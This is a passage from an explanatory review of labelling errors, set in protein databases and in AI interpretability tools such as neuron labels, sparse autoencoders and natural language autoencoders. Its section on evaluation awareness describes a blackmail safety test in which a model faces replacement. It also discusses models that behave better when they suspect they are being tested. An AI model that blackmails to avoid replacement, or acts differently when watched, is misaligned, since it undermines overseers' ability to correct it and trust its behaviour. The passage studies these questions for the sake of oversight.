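Rembeza and Engqvist then looked at every enzyme class in BRENDA, using about 5.3 million representative sequences. They found that 17.8% of the sequences shared less than 25% of their amino acids with the closest tested or curated enzyme in the same class, and 18.1% lacked the domains found in those enzymes. Even classes that industry relies on had this problem. BRENDA listed 141 characterised lipases, enzymes that break down fats, but 55% of the sequences in that class were below the 25% threshold.

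These figures measure how many labels lack support, not how many are wrong. As an estimate of wrong labels, they could be too high, because unrelated enzymes can carry out the same reaction and the databases don't record every experiment. They could also be too low, because a protein that closely resembles a tested enzyme but works on a different molecule would count as supported. Most of the errors in NR were of roughly this kind.

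### Checking a program's new predictions

*Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* describes DeepECtransformer, a machine-learning program that predicts an enzyme's EC number from its amino acid sequence. It predicted EC numbers for 464 *E. coli* proteins that had little experimental evidence. Its developers tested three of these proteins in the laboratory, and all three had the predicted activity.

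de Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, checked 453 of the predictions individually. They compared each one with UniProt's entry, published experiments and what biologists know about the chemistry of *E. coli*.

| Verdict | Predictions |
|---|---|
| Correct, but UniProt already had the function | 136 |
| Correct, but vaguer than UniProt | 27 |
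| Correct and missing from UniProt | 3 |
| Uncertain | 42 |
| Contradicted by published evidence | 119 |
| A number wrongly repeated across several proteins | 126 |

Of all the predictions, 37% were correct and 54% were wrong. But most of the correct ones repeated annotations already in UniProt, many of which the program had seen in training. Of the 290 predictions that added to UniProt's annotations or disagreed with them, 245 (84%) were wrong and only 3 were clearly right.

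Some of the errors would have been obvious to a biologist. The program labelled one protein as the enzyme that makes mycothiol, a molecule that *E. coli* doesn't produce. It labelled 12 proteins as histidine kinases, a common type of bacterial sensor, though none resembled one and experiments had already shown that 8 had other functions. De Crécy-Lagard and colleagues suspect that the program gives labels that were common in its training data when it finds nothing informative in the sequence. In support of this, they found that correct predictions depended strongly on a few amino acids, while wrong ones didn't depend much on any.

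YciO, one of the three proteins that passed the laboratory test, shows that a label can be true in the test tube but not in the cell. In the test tube, YciO made the predicted product, but about 20,000 times more slowly than TsaC, the enzyme known to make it in *E. coli*. Experiments on living cells showed that YciO does not perform TsaC's function there. It is therefore correct to label YciO as able to catalyse this reaction, but database users usually want to know whether a protein carries out the reaction in the cell, and YciO does not.

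### Why these figures don't describe a whole database

A database's overall error rate is the average of the rates in its parts, weighted by their size:

*E* = ∑ *s*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ

where *s*ᵢ is the share of all labels that belong to group *i* and *E*ᵢ is the error rate in that group. Suppose that difficult enzyme families supply 10% of the labels and have an error rate of 40%, while everything else has an error rate of 2%. The database's overall rate is then 5.8%. A study that sampled only the difficult families would report 40%, and it would be right about those families.

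Schnoes and colleagues chose superfamilies whose members look alike but carry out different reactions, and they warn that their results can't be generalised to whole databases. Error rates in other families are also hard to estimate, because the study found no correlation between a family's error rate and any of the characteristics it tested, including the family's size and how much its sequences varied.

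The *E. coli* predictions were an even less typical sample. They covered proteins whose function biologists had failed to determine after decades of work on one of the best-studied organisms, so a program that gets most of them wrong may still do well on ordinary proteins.

In principle, the solution is to test a random sample from the whole database, but this is hard to do in the laboratory. In Rembeza and Engqvist's study, 47% of the chosen proteins were lost because they didn't dissolve, and proteins from archaea and eukaryotes failed more often than those from bacteria. The proteins left to test would therefore no longer be a random sample. Researchers would also need a suitable assay for every function in the sample, and a negative result could mean only that a protein had folded wrongly.

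### High explanation scores and unreliable labels

A label for a neuron or feature can have an explanation score of 0.9 and still fail badly on text that the researchers didn't use, so a reported score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the label is wrong about 10% of the time.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried to label neurons in the last layer of BERT, an older language model from Google. They ran the model on a large collection of questions from the website Quora and read the sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, these were questions about the meaning of songs. The label seemed obvious, but the pattern changed when they tried other collections. The neuron's top sentences began with dates in passages from Wikipedia, and described people taking things out of pockets, coats and briefcases in novels.

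The researchers found the same thing with other neurons. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in 14% of the random sets. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Someone who used only one collection would have written a clear label and had no reason to doubt it.

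Bolukbasi and colleagues also tried random directions in the model's activations, which they had no reason to expect to be meaningful. Both readers found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for these directions too. The main reason is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each collection of text also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out different topics in each. A clear pattern in a neuron's top examples is therefore weak evidence that the neuron represents the concept they share.

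Labels written by language models have similar weaknesses. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked labels that GPT-4 had written for neurons in GPT-2 XL using the method of Bills and colleagues. Out of about 300,000 labels, the researchers tested a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 highest-scoring ones, which had explanation scores of at least 0.8.

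They treated each label as a prediction that the neuron would be active on everything the label covered and nothing else. For the label "days of the week", a language model listed words that the label covered and put them in sentences, and the researchers checked whether the neuron was active on those words. They also searched a large body of text for words that did activate the neuron, and checked whether the label covered them. This gives two measures:

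precision = *b* / *c*

recall = *b* / *a*

Here *c* is the number of test cases that the label covers, *a* is the number in which the neuron is active, and *b* is the number in which both are true. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, then, the neurons were inactive in about a third of the cases their labels covered, and the labels covered only half of the cases that activated the neurons. The "days of the week" neuron was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also responded to a word in a sentence about Philadelphia.

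The labels still contained information, because labels paired with neurons at random predicted almost nothing. But within this group, labels with higher explanation scores weren't more accurate (the correlation was −0.1).

Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label can get a high score. The score used only ten passages for each neuron, five that activated it most and five chosen at random. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label is wrong about "2001", but the score can't reflect that unless "2001" appears in one of the passages. If 1% of passages contain it, the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

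1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

The other 95% of the time, the label could get a perfect score. A test that deliberately includes "2001" would catch the mistake immediately.

The researchers also tested whether the labels identified neurons that the model uses. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL prompts that required it to work out a number or name a country's capital. They then replaced some neurons' values with those from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than neurons chosen at random. Neurons chosen because their activity followed the relevant words had much more effect. The model evidently used some neurons for these tasks, but the labels were a poor guide to which ones.

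Those labels describe neurons. Sparse autoencoders may give cleaner units to label, but their explanation scores have their own problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained them on copies of the models with random weights, which have learned nothing.

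A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the marked words in a passage had activated the feature. Features from the random models often scored about as well as features from the trained ones. The gap was clear in the smallest models but narrow in the larger ones. When the researchers replaced every word in the input with fresh random numbers as a control, the scores fell to about the level of guessing, so the test did not give every feature a high score.

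The labels for the random models may have been accurate. A random network still gives the same word similar activations each time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that responds to that word, and a label that names the word is accurate. Heap and colleagues found that features in the random models mostly responded to one or a few words at every layer. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The scores didn't capture this difference. A label can be accurate and score highly even if the feature has no part in what the model has learned to do.

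### Natural language autoencoders

A feature's label describes what a component does in general. Some newer tools instead describe a model's activations at a single token. Anthropic introduced one such tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026). An NLA writes a few short paragraphs about the activations, so researchers don't have to find and label features first.

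An NLA contains two copies of the model under study. One, the verbalizer, receives the activations from a single layer at a single token and writes a description of them. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the original activations. Training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that stop at random points and writes down what a language model would probably be thinking about at each point. The researchers train the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and train the reconstructor to do the reverse.
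2. The verbalizer describes new activations and the reconstructor tries to recover them. The verbalizer gets a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer, and the reconstructor learns to reduce its errors. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing from changing too much, so the descriptions stay readable.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

*F* = 1 − ∑|*h* − *r*|² / ∑|*h* − *m*|²

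where *h* is the original set of activations, *r* is the reconstruction and *m* is the average over many tokens. A perfect reconstruction gives 1, and always guessing the average gives 0. The first stage of training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4 and the second reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the second stage directly rewards a description for being true.

Many of the claims in the descriptions are false. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a text about Korean historical records, the NLA's description included the false claim that the text mentioned a source called *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them against that text. They report that false claims were common and did not become less common with further training.

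Some claims proved more reliable than others:

- Claims about the theme of a text were true more often than claims about names, and specific details such as quotations were often wrong. Even the false claims usually had something to do with the text.
- A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.
- Deleting true claims from a description made the reconstruction worse than deleting false ones did. This was true on average, but the effect was too noisy to settle whether any one claim was true.

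Other researchers later tested how much the descriptions depend on Claude's initial summaries. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and varied what Claude wrote. When every summary ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the second stage soon removed that sentence, because text that is identical in every summary can't help with reconstruction.

False summaries were harder to get rid of. The researchers asked Claude to write untrue statements about each text and trained an NLA on them. This NLA's fraction of variance explained ended at 0.68, almost the same as the 0.70 of a normally trained NLA, but only 0.7% of its claims about the text were true. Even in the normally trained NLA, the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during the second stage. False statements can evidently carry enough information to reconstruct the activations, perhaps because the false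 summaries still varied with the topic and usually quoted the last word of the text correctly.

The exact percentages probably don't apply to Anthropic's own NLAs, because the researchers used a small model and relatively little training data. They put the accuracy of the Opus 4.6 NLA much higher, at 64% for themes, 28% for names and 24% for details. The experiment still shows that an accurate reconstruction is not good evidence that a description is true.

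### Claims about what a model is thinking

Anyone can check a claim about the input text by reading the text. The most interesting claims in an NLA's descriptions are about the model's thinking, and no one has correct answers to check those against. Researchers also can't assume that the two kinds of claim have the same error rate. The verbalizer is a language model, so it could infer something plausible that the activations don't contain.

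Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied this problem with evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in real use. In one safety test, Claude Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the researchers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In one run it didn't, and it never mentioned a test, but the NLA's descriptions included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

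Because the researchers couldn't observe whether Opus 4.6 really suspected a test, they changed conditions in ways that should make suspicion more or less likely and checked whether the descriptions changed to match. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if any of the tokens' descriptions indicated it.

They first compared evaluations with real use. Descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% for 10 of the 16 evaluations, including 7 in which the model never mentioned being tested.

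They then altered the model's activations directly. To find the direction, they compared its activations on two similar prompts, only one of which included a statement that it was being tested. Pushing the activations towards awareness of being tested raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

Finally, they had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 evaluations to sound more like ordinary requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The rate fell or stayed the same in every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

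These results make it unlikely that the descriptions of awareness are pure invention. But in two of the tests, the verbalizer might mention being tested because the text looks like an exam question, whether or not the model suspects anything. The researchers tried to limit this by not counting descriptions that merely mentioned an exam-like format. The experiment that altered the activations is less open to this objection, but it shows only that the NLA responds when researchers add a sense of being tested, and the model's ordinary suspicions might look different.

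The rates can't be read as probabilities either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Sampling 100 tokens instead of 50 could only have raised the rate or left it unchanged. In the blackmail test, the NLA descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model openly stated it, so they also miss some cases.

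Researchers can sometimes confirm a claim about a model's thinking from other evidence. An early version of Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found prompts translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language. In another case, the descriptions suggested the model planned to end a line of poetry with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into activations and used the difference to alter the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time.

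### Error rates for feature labels

None of these studies gives an error rate for a whole catalogue of feature labels, such as the one on Neuronpedia. Huang and colleagues came closest, but they tested only neuron labels from a single model, and only those in the top 0.6% by explanation score. They also reported precision and recall, which measure how well each label fits, so calculating an error rate would require deciding how poor a fit counts as wrong.

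A catalogue-wide rate should be easier to measure than the equivalent for proteins. If researchers check *n* labels chosen at random, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is about

1.96 × √(*E* × (1 − *E*) / *n*)

With a random sample of 400 labels, the margin of error is at most 5 percentage points, whether the catalogue contains ten thousand labels or ten million. Testing a feature doesn't require synthesising and dissolving it, as testing a protein can, and researchers with access to the model can run it on any text. They would still have to choose that text carefully, since a label that is accurate on Wikipedia may be wrong on novels.

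## How one wrong label becomes many

When a curator mislabels one protein, the error can spread as other people or programs reuse the label. In copying, they give the label to items that resemble the original. In chaining, each stage of a pipeline takes the previous stage's output as its input. In feedback, existing labels become training data for a program that writes new ones. Biologists have documented copying for decades. Researchers have measured the spread of errors much less in circuit analysis, which relies more on chaining and feedback.

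### A model of copying

When a program copies a label to a similar protein, it can pass on an old mistake or make a new one, and later programs can copy that mistake from the new entry. In 2002, Gilks, Audit and colleagues introduced a probabilistic theory of how errors spread this way in a simple database. They applied it to databases arranged in levels in *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (2005). According to *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (Bell, Collison and Lord, 2013), research of this kind concluded that annotation becomes less accurate as a database grows.

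A simpler model, with invented numbers, shows why. Suppose that biologists have tested every protein in a small database and that a share *e*₀ of the labels is wrong. The database then grows. Biologists test a share *c* of the new entries, with the same error rate. Every other new entry copies its label from an existing entry picked at random, and the copying goes wrong with probability *t*. Nobody corrects anything, and a wrong label never becomes right by luck. If a share *E* of the database is wrong at some point, the chance that the next entry is wrong is

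*F* = *c* × *e*₀ + (1 − *c*) × [*t* + (1 − *t*) × *E*]

The part in square brackets is the chance that a copied label is wrong, either because the copying failed or because the source was already wrong. While *F* is larger than *E*, each new entry makes the database slightly worse. The decline stops when the two are equal, at

*E* = [*c* × *e*₀ + (1 − *c*) × *t*] / [1 − (1 − *c*) × (1 − *t*)]

With *c* = 1%, *e*₀ = 2% and *t* = 5%, this long-run error rate is about 84%. No real database would get there, because the approach is extremely slow. After growth by a factor *g*, the error rate is roughly

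*E* = 0.835 − 0.815 × *g*^(−0.06)

Growing a thousandfold takes the database from 2% to about 29%, and growing a millionfold takes it to about 48%. It would have to grow by a factor of about 10²³ to reach 80%.

The result after thousandfold growth arises because the average entry is by then between six and seven copies away from a laboratory test. A label with a 95% chance of being copied correctly each time has only about a 71% chance of being copied correctly every time.

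The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| New entries copy from | Tested (*c*) | Copying error (*t*) | Wrong after thousandfold growth | Wrong in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any entry | 1% | 5% | 29% | 84% |
| Any entry | 3.3% | 5% | 27% | 60% |
| Any entry | 1% | 0.45% | 5% | 32% |
| Tested entries only | 1% | 5% | 7% | 7% |

The 3.3% is based on *Biological databases in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Pop, Attwood and colleagues, 2025), which reports that in 2017 only about 7,000 of the 214,000 UniProt proteins with a unique EC number had experimental evidence for it. Testing three times as many proteins barely helps in the model, because programs still copy from the untested ones. The 0.45% is the error rate that Levy and colleagues measured for copying from the best match, in a test where every protein had a known relative. An error rate that low would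 make a large difference, but the rate would probably be higher for harder proteins.

Copying only from tested entries keeps the error rate of new entries at about 7% however large the database gets, and it needs no extra experiments. However, the nearest tested protein is often a more distant relative than the nearest protein of any kind, so *t* would rise, and some proteins would have no source to copy from. The model does not include these effects.

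UniProt recomputes its automatic annotations at every release, so the assumption that nobody corrects wrong labels is too pessimistic there. It is nearly true for an archive such as GenBank. When Schnoes and colleagues rechecked 111 of the sequences they had found mislabelled in GenBank's NR collection, 96% still had the same label, and submitters had corrected only three.

### Copied errors in protein databases

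Schnoes and colleagues also sorted the NR sequences from their 37 enzyme families by year of submission. Almost none of the sequences from 1993 had a wrong label, compared with about 40% of those from 2005. As Wong and colleagues point out, most of the wrong labels named a related enzyme family but gave the protein's general function correctly.

Copying would produce a rise like this, but it isn't the only possible cause. Over the same years, sequencing projects submitted more and more proteins that nobody had studied. Labels for such proteins would be wrong more often even if every program copied from a correct source. The worked model predicts that about a third of new entries would be wrong after thousandfold growth. Its closeness to the 40% figure is a coincidence, because the model's numbers are invented and these 37 families are harder to annotate than most.

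To look for copying more directly, Schnoes and colleagues linked similar proteins in a network and watched it grow year by year. Proteins with a wrong label often started out alone and later gained close relatives with the same wrong label. For example, one protein labeled a mandelate racemase is almost certainly a fuconate dehydratase, and 11 very similar sequences have the same wrong label. Schnoes and colleagues call copying "a possible interpretation", because NR doesn't record how each sequence got its label. Several teams could also have run similar software on similar proteins and made the same mistake independently.

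A shared spelling mistake is better evidence of copying, since analysing a protein would not lead two teams to the same misspelling. Promponas, Iliopoulos and Ouzounis (2015), in *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction*, found 99 protein entries whose descriptions misspelled "putative" as "putaitve". Of these, 62 fell into eight families of similar proteins, as expected if programs had copied the description from one relative to another. But six of the eight families came from a single genome project, so much of the copying may have happened within one team's pipeline.

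Bell and colleagues measured copying across UniProt by following individual sentences from release to release. In a 2012 release, the unreviewed part contained about 26.7 million sentences of annotation but only 8,131 different ones. Each different sentence appeared in thousands of entries on average, compared with about nine in Swiss-Prot. UniProt's pipelines are designed to reuse sentences this way, and a sentence can be correct in every entry that has it.

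When someone corrects or deletes a sentence in one database entry, copies can remain in others. Bell and colleagues found more than 8,000 sentences that remained elsewhere in UniProt after being removed from the entries where they first occurred. They checked a subset and judged about 30% of the sentences wrong and another 35% inconsistent. Those rates apply only to sentences that a curator or program had already removed from their source, and such sentences are much more likely than others to be wrong.

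Curated entries can also spread a mistake. The worm protein that Kunin and Ouzounis found in Swiss-Prot was wrongly named "subunit H" of a proton pump, and related proteins from cattle and humans had the same name. The cattle protein's entry used this name even though it cited a suitable paper and listed the correct name as a synonym.

Errors also spread from one database to another. Goudey and colleagues describe how one DNA sequence submitted to GenBank can lead to protein records in GenPept, RefSeq and TrEMBL, all of which may then be used to annotate later submissions. Schnoes and colleagues give the example of a soybean protein that both GenBank and Swiss-Prot listed as lactoylglutathione lyase, although an experiment had shown that it was a different enzyme. Errors can spread through scientific papers too. Pop and colleagues cite a group of enzymes that were listed with the wrong function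 in databases and publications for more than 20 years.

### Errors that pass from stage to stage

In May 2010 a database received an entry for a fungal protein that appeared to combine Nup75, part of the pores in the wall of the cell nucleus, with the enzyme aconitase. Promponas and colleagues found no sign in RNA data that the fungus makes such a protein. They think the error arose when software pieced the genome together from short stretches of DNA. The next stage of the analysis, a search for known protein families, correctly identified both parts, even though the combined sequence doesn't exist.

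Copying then spread the error. Between 2012 and 2014, four Nup75 proteins from other fungi entered the databases described as aconitases, although they don't appear to be related to aconitases. Anyone who checked only the last copying step would have found a real similarity to an existing entry.

Automated circuit analysis has a similar sequence of stages. To see how errors could accumulate, suppose that

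- a language model describes each feature correctly 90% of the time;
- it puts the feature in the right supernode 95% of the time;
- it summarises the graph correctly, given the supernodes, 95% of the time;
- another model, acting as judge, gives the right verdict on the summary 90% of the time.

If the errors are independent and any one of them spoils the result, the chance that everything is right is

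0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

These rates are again invented. Researchers haven't measured the equivalent rates for a real pipeline, and explanation scores can't stand in for them.

If the stages aren't independent, the share of cases that are entirely correct could be anywhere from 70%, when no two stages fail on the same case, to 90%, when they all fail on the same cases. Shared failures therefore leave more cases correct, but they also make the judge useless, because it gives the wrong verdict on exactly the cases where the other stages fail.

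Grouping features can also remove errors. Suppose that five features play the same role, and that the label for their supernode follows the majority of their five descriptions. If each description is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability

10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.99

This improvement depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that the model writing the descriptions misunderstands the concept in 5% of cases and gets all five wrong, while its other mistakes remain independent. Each description is still right 90% of the time, but the majority is now right only about 95% of the time. If all the errors were shared, the majority would be right 90% of the time, the same as a single description.

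When one model writes every description from the same kind of evidence, the descriptions are likely to share errors. Bolukbasi and colleagues found a BERT neuron that seemed to represent questions about songs, but only because they were reading text from Quora. Five neurons with similar activity would probably all have received that label, and the matching labels would have made it look more reliable than it was.

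The order of the stages also determines where an error can spread. In Patel and colleagues' pipeline, a wrong description can put a feature in the wrong supernode, and the final review may miss the mistake because it relies on the same descriptions. Using other models as judges only partly solves this, because in the feature test they still read GPT-5 mini's descriptions.

ADAG, the pipeline that Arora and colleagues built, groups the neurons before any model describes them, so a bad description can't put a neuron in the wrong group. ADAG also averages the measurements over each group before a model describes it, which reduces the influence of a neuron that doesn't belong.

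In the later stages of ADAG, two small models fine-tuned from Llama write and score the descriptions of inputs, and Claude Haiku 4.5 does both for outputs. Claude Opus 4.6 then combines the best input and output descriptions into a short label. It normally receives the group's top examples as well, so it may be able to detect a description that doesn't fit them.

Haiku scores its own descriptions, but the score compares Haiku's predictions with measured effects on the model, so Haiku's agreement alone doesn't raise a false description's score. A vague description could still score well if Haiku reliably interprets its own wording as intended, even though a person or a different model might read the same words differently.

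### Labels as training data

Biologists have long used computed annotations to produce new ones. Goudey and colleagues describe loops in which protein records help define families, which are then used to annotate new records. ProtNLM, the language model that names proteins for UniProt, was trained partly on names that earlier programs had generated.

Pop and colleagues compare this to model collapse, in which machine-learning models deteriorate after repeated training on their own output. They consider it an open question whether programs that annotate proteins deteriorate in the same way. They acknowledge that warnings from the 1990s may seem overstated in hindsight. Biology has made great progress with imperfect databases, perhaps because errors cancel out, large amounts of good data outweigh them, or researchers catch them in later experiments. But those experiments cost money, and few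 studies have tried to measure the harm.

In interpretability, researchers have used Neuronpedia's labels to train models that write new ones. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained language models, called explainers, to label the features of Llama 3.1 8B. They inserted a feature's direction into the explainer as if it were a word, asked what activates the feature, and trained the explainer to reproduce Neuronpedia's label. Another language model then rated how closely the explainers' labels matched Neuronpedia's on 1,550 features left out of the training. An explainer built from Llama 3.1 8B itself scored about 76 out of 100.

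Neuronpedia's labels score 100 on this scale by definition, so an explainer that corrected a wrong label would lose points. Li and colleagues therefore also scored both sets of labels with a simulator. The trained explainer's labels scored about 45 and Neuronpedia's scored 43. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in the Neuronpedia labels.

So training on faulty labels can produce slightly better ones, at least by this measure, probably because random mistakes don't teach a model anything consistent. If a tenth of the labels for features about Texas are wrong, each in a different way, an explainer will probably still learn to write "Texas", but if most of them are "cowboys", it will learn to write that instead. Feedback can therefore reduce random errors while preserving systematic ones.

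Li and colleagues also trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, which makes it a weaker check on systematic errors. It may have learned to interpret those labels generously, although this effect is limited because its predictions have to match real activations.

A small set of labels can also influence many others. With 1,024 training labels per layer, the explainer reached 71% of its final score for agreement with Neuronpedia. Each layer has about 131,000 features, so a consistent error in those 1,024 labels could affect more than a hundred times as many.

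In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on Google's Gemma 3 models, with up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels for each sparse autoencoder. People also use Neuronpedia's catalogue of labels directly. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) notes that practitioners often rely on such labels to understand a model's internals and to act on them.

Before training, Meng and colleagues had a language model remove poor labels. It checked whether a feature's top examples shared a clear pattern, whether the label was specific, and whether the examples supported it. This should remove obviously vague or wrong labels, but it is less likely to catch a label that fits the top examples and fails on other text, because Neuronpedia's labels also come from top examples.

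A judge found that 52% of the best version's new labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on 1,000 features that had passed the filter. The other 48% weren't necessarily wrong. For example, Neuronpedia labels one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", and the trained model labels it "forever". The word that activates the feature most is always "forever", so the new label seems more accurate. Meng and colleagues chose that example to show a difference, so it doesn't indicate how often the trained model improves on Neuronpedia.

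They warn that their system "may inherit errors" from the labels it learned from, and that nobody should treat its output as verified without an independent check. The warning about inherited errors is a prediction, because their experiments measured agreement with Neuronpedia and did not trace wrong labels from the training data into new ones.

### Carrying labels to other features and models

Biologists transfer labels between similar proteins, and Li and colleagues tried the equivalent for features as a baseline for their trained explainers. They gave each new feature the label of the training feature with the most similar direction. The copied labels scored 58.5 out of 100 for agreement with Neuronpedia, well below the trained explainer's 76.

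Levy and colleagues got the right EC number for more than 99% of enzymes by copying it from the best match. This result and the one for feature labels aren't directly comparable, because an EC number is either right or wrong, while a feature label can get partial credit. Even so, similar directions seem to be a much poorer guide to a feature's label than similar sequences are to an enzyme's function. Researchers who filled a catalogue by copying labels between features should expect a high value of *t*.

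An explainer trained on one sparse autoencoder can be used on another. Meng and colleagues applied theirs to a smaller autoencoder from the same layer of the same language model. The explainer's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's on 64% of the 1,000 standard test features, compared with 52% for the autoencoder it was trained on. The smaller autoencoder has different features, which may be easier to label.

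Moving to a different language model takes an extra step, since the same direction can mean different things in two models. Meng and colleagues ran two models on the same text and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used this map to translate features from smaller Gemma models into the activation space of the 27-billion-parameter model, which then labelled them.

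| Model the features come from | Agreement, explainer trained on that model | Agreement, explainer borrowed from the 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 17.6% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.6% | 32.8% |

The borrowed explainer did about as well as the small model's own explainer and somewhat worse than the medium model's. All of these rates are low, so filling a catalogue this way would add many labels that conflict with the existing ones. If the explainer has learned a systematic error from the large model's labels, it could repeat that error in every model it labels.

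Li and colleagues found that an explainer built from the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B labelled the original model's features about as well as one built from the original, with a score of 77 for agreement with Neuronpedia. This suggests that further training leaves much of a model's internal representation intact. But someone who keeps a catalogue of labels after updating the model assumes that each feature keeps its function, and neither Li and colleagues nor Meng and colleagues tested that.

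### Observed and predicted spread in interpretability

Researchers have directly observed errors passing from training data into a labeller, but only errors they had planted. A natural language autoencoder trained on false summaries went on making false claims, although a second stage of training removed a planted sentence about Carthage. The explainers from Li and colleagues and from Meng and colleagues have no second stage. Their training rewards them only for reproducing the given label, so a phrase that appeared in every training label would probably appear in every new label too.

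Wrong labels that nobody planted have also reached the evaluation of later tools. Haklay and colleagues used published circuit labels, some of them faulty, to grade their automated agent. Without the re-test, they would have counted some disagreements as the agent's mistakes when the published labels were wrong.

The rest is still prediction. No one seems to have published an example of a wrong Neuronpedia label spreading to the labels of other features, like the aconitase error that Promponas and colleagues traced through four later entries. Nor have researchers trained a series of explainers, each on the previous one's labels, to see whether the labels get worse. Both experiments would be fairly inexpensive with the small open models used in these studies. A researcher could plant a harmless misspelling in a known share of the training labels and count how often it appears in the new ones.

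## Standards for validating a label

Passing a test supports a label only if a wrong label would probably have failed the same test. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × *P*(pass | right) / *P*(pass | wrong)

Suppose a label has a 50% chance of being right before it is tested. If right labels pass the test 90% of the time and wrong ones pass it 80% of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 53%. If the rates are instead 60% and 2%, a pass raises it to 97%, even though 40% of right labels fail. Researchers usually report how often their labels pass. It is harder to find out how often wrong labels would pass, and the tests in both fields differ most on this point.

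### Blind contests for gene finders

Developers of gene-finding programs used to test them on a few hundred short sequences, each containing a single gene. *EGASP* (Guigó, Flicek and colleagues, 2006) says this made the problem too simple and led people to overestimate the programs' accuracy. Many developers also kept their programs in-house, so nobody else could check the results.

In 1999 biologists organised a contest called the Genome Annotation Assessment Project (GASP). They gave twelve research groups a well-studied stretch of fruit fly DNA, 2.9 million letters long, and compared the groups' predictions with annotations that hadn't yet been published. They published the results in 2000.

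The organisers had no complete and correct list of the genes, so they used two imperfect ones. The first contained only 43 gene structures, but each was based on a full-length RNA copy of the gene, so a program that missed one had almost certainly made a mistake. The second contained 222 genes annotated by fly experts, and the organisers used it to judge whether a predicted gene was real.

Several programs correctly identified more than 95% of the letters that encode protein. The best ones correctly located both ends of more than three quarters of the exons. No program got every exon right in more than 44% of the genes.

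Both answer keys had faults. The organisers later withdrew four of the 43 "reliable" genes. Of the 222 expert annotations, 40 were based entirely on the predictions of gene-finding programs, so a contestant could score well by making the same mistakes as those programs. In one place, most contestants predicted a gene that was in neither key. It may well be real, but the scoring counted it as an error.

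EGASP, the human version, took place in 2005 and covered 44 regions that made up about 1% of the genome. The organisers released the annotations for 13 regions as training material and held back the other 31 until after the deadline. Eighteen groups submitted 30 sets of predictions.

The answer key was better this time. *GENCODE* (Harrow, Denoeud and colleagues, 2006) describes how curators annotated the regions by hand, laboratories tested the proposed genes, and the curators then revised their annotations. The table gives the share of the key recovered by four of the leading programs, each of which used a different kind of evidence.

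| Program | Evidence | Coding letters | Exons | Genes | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JIGSAW | Everything available | 95% | 81% | 73% | 34% |
| Ensembl | RNA and proteins | 90% | 78% | 72% | 40% |
| N-SCAN | Comparison with other genomes | 85% | 68% | 35% | 17% |
| AUGUSTUS | Human DNA alone | 79% | 52% | 24% | 11% |

A gene counted as found if the program got at least one of its transcripts exactly right. Many human genes have several transcripts, because cells can join the exons in different combinations, and every contestant recovered less than 45% of the transcripts. Researchers could therefore trust the best programs to show roughly where the genes are, but not to give the exact protein sequences.

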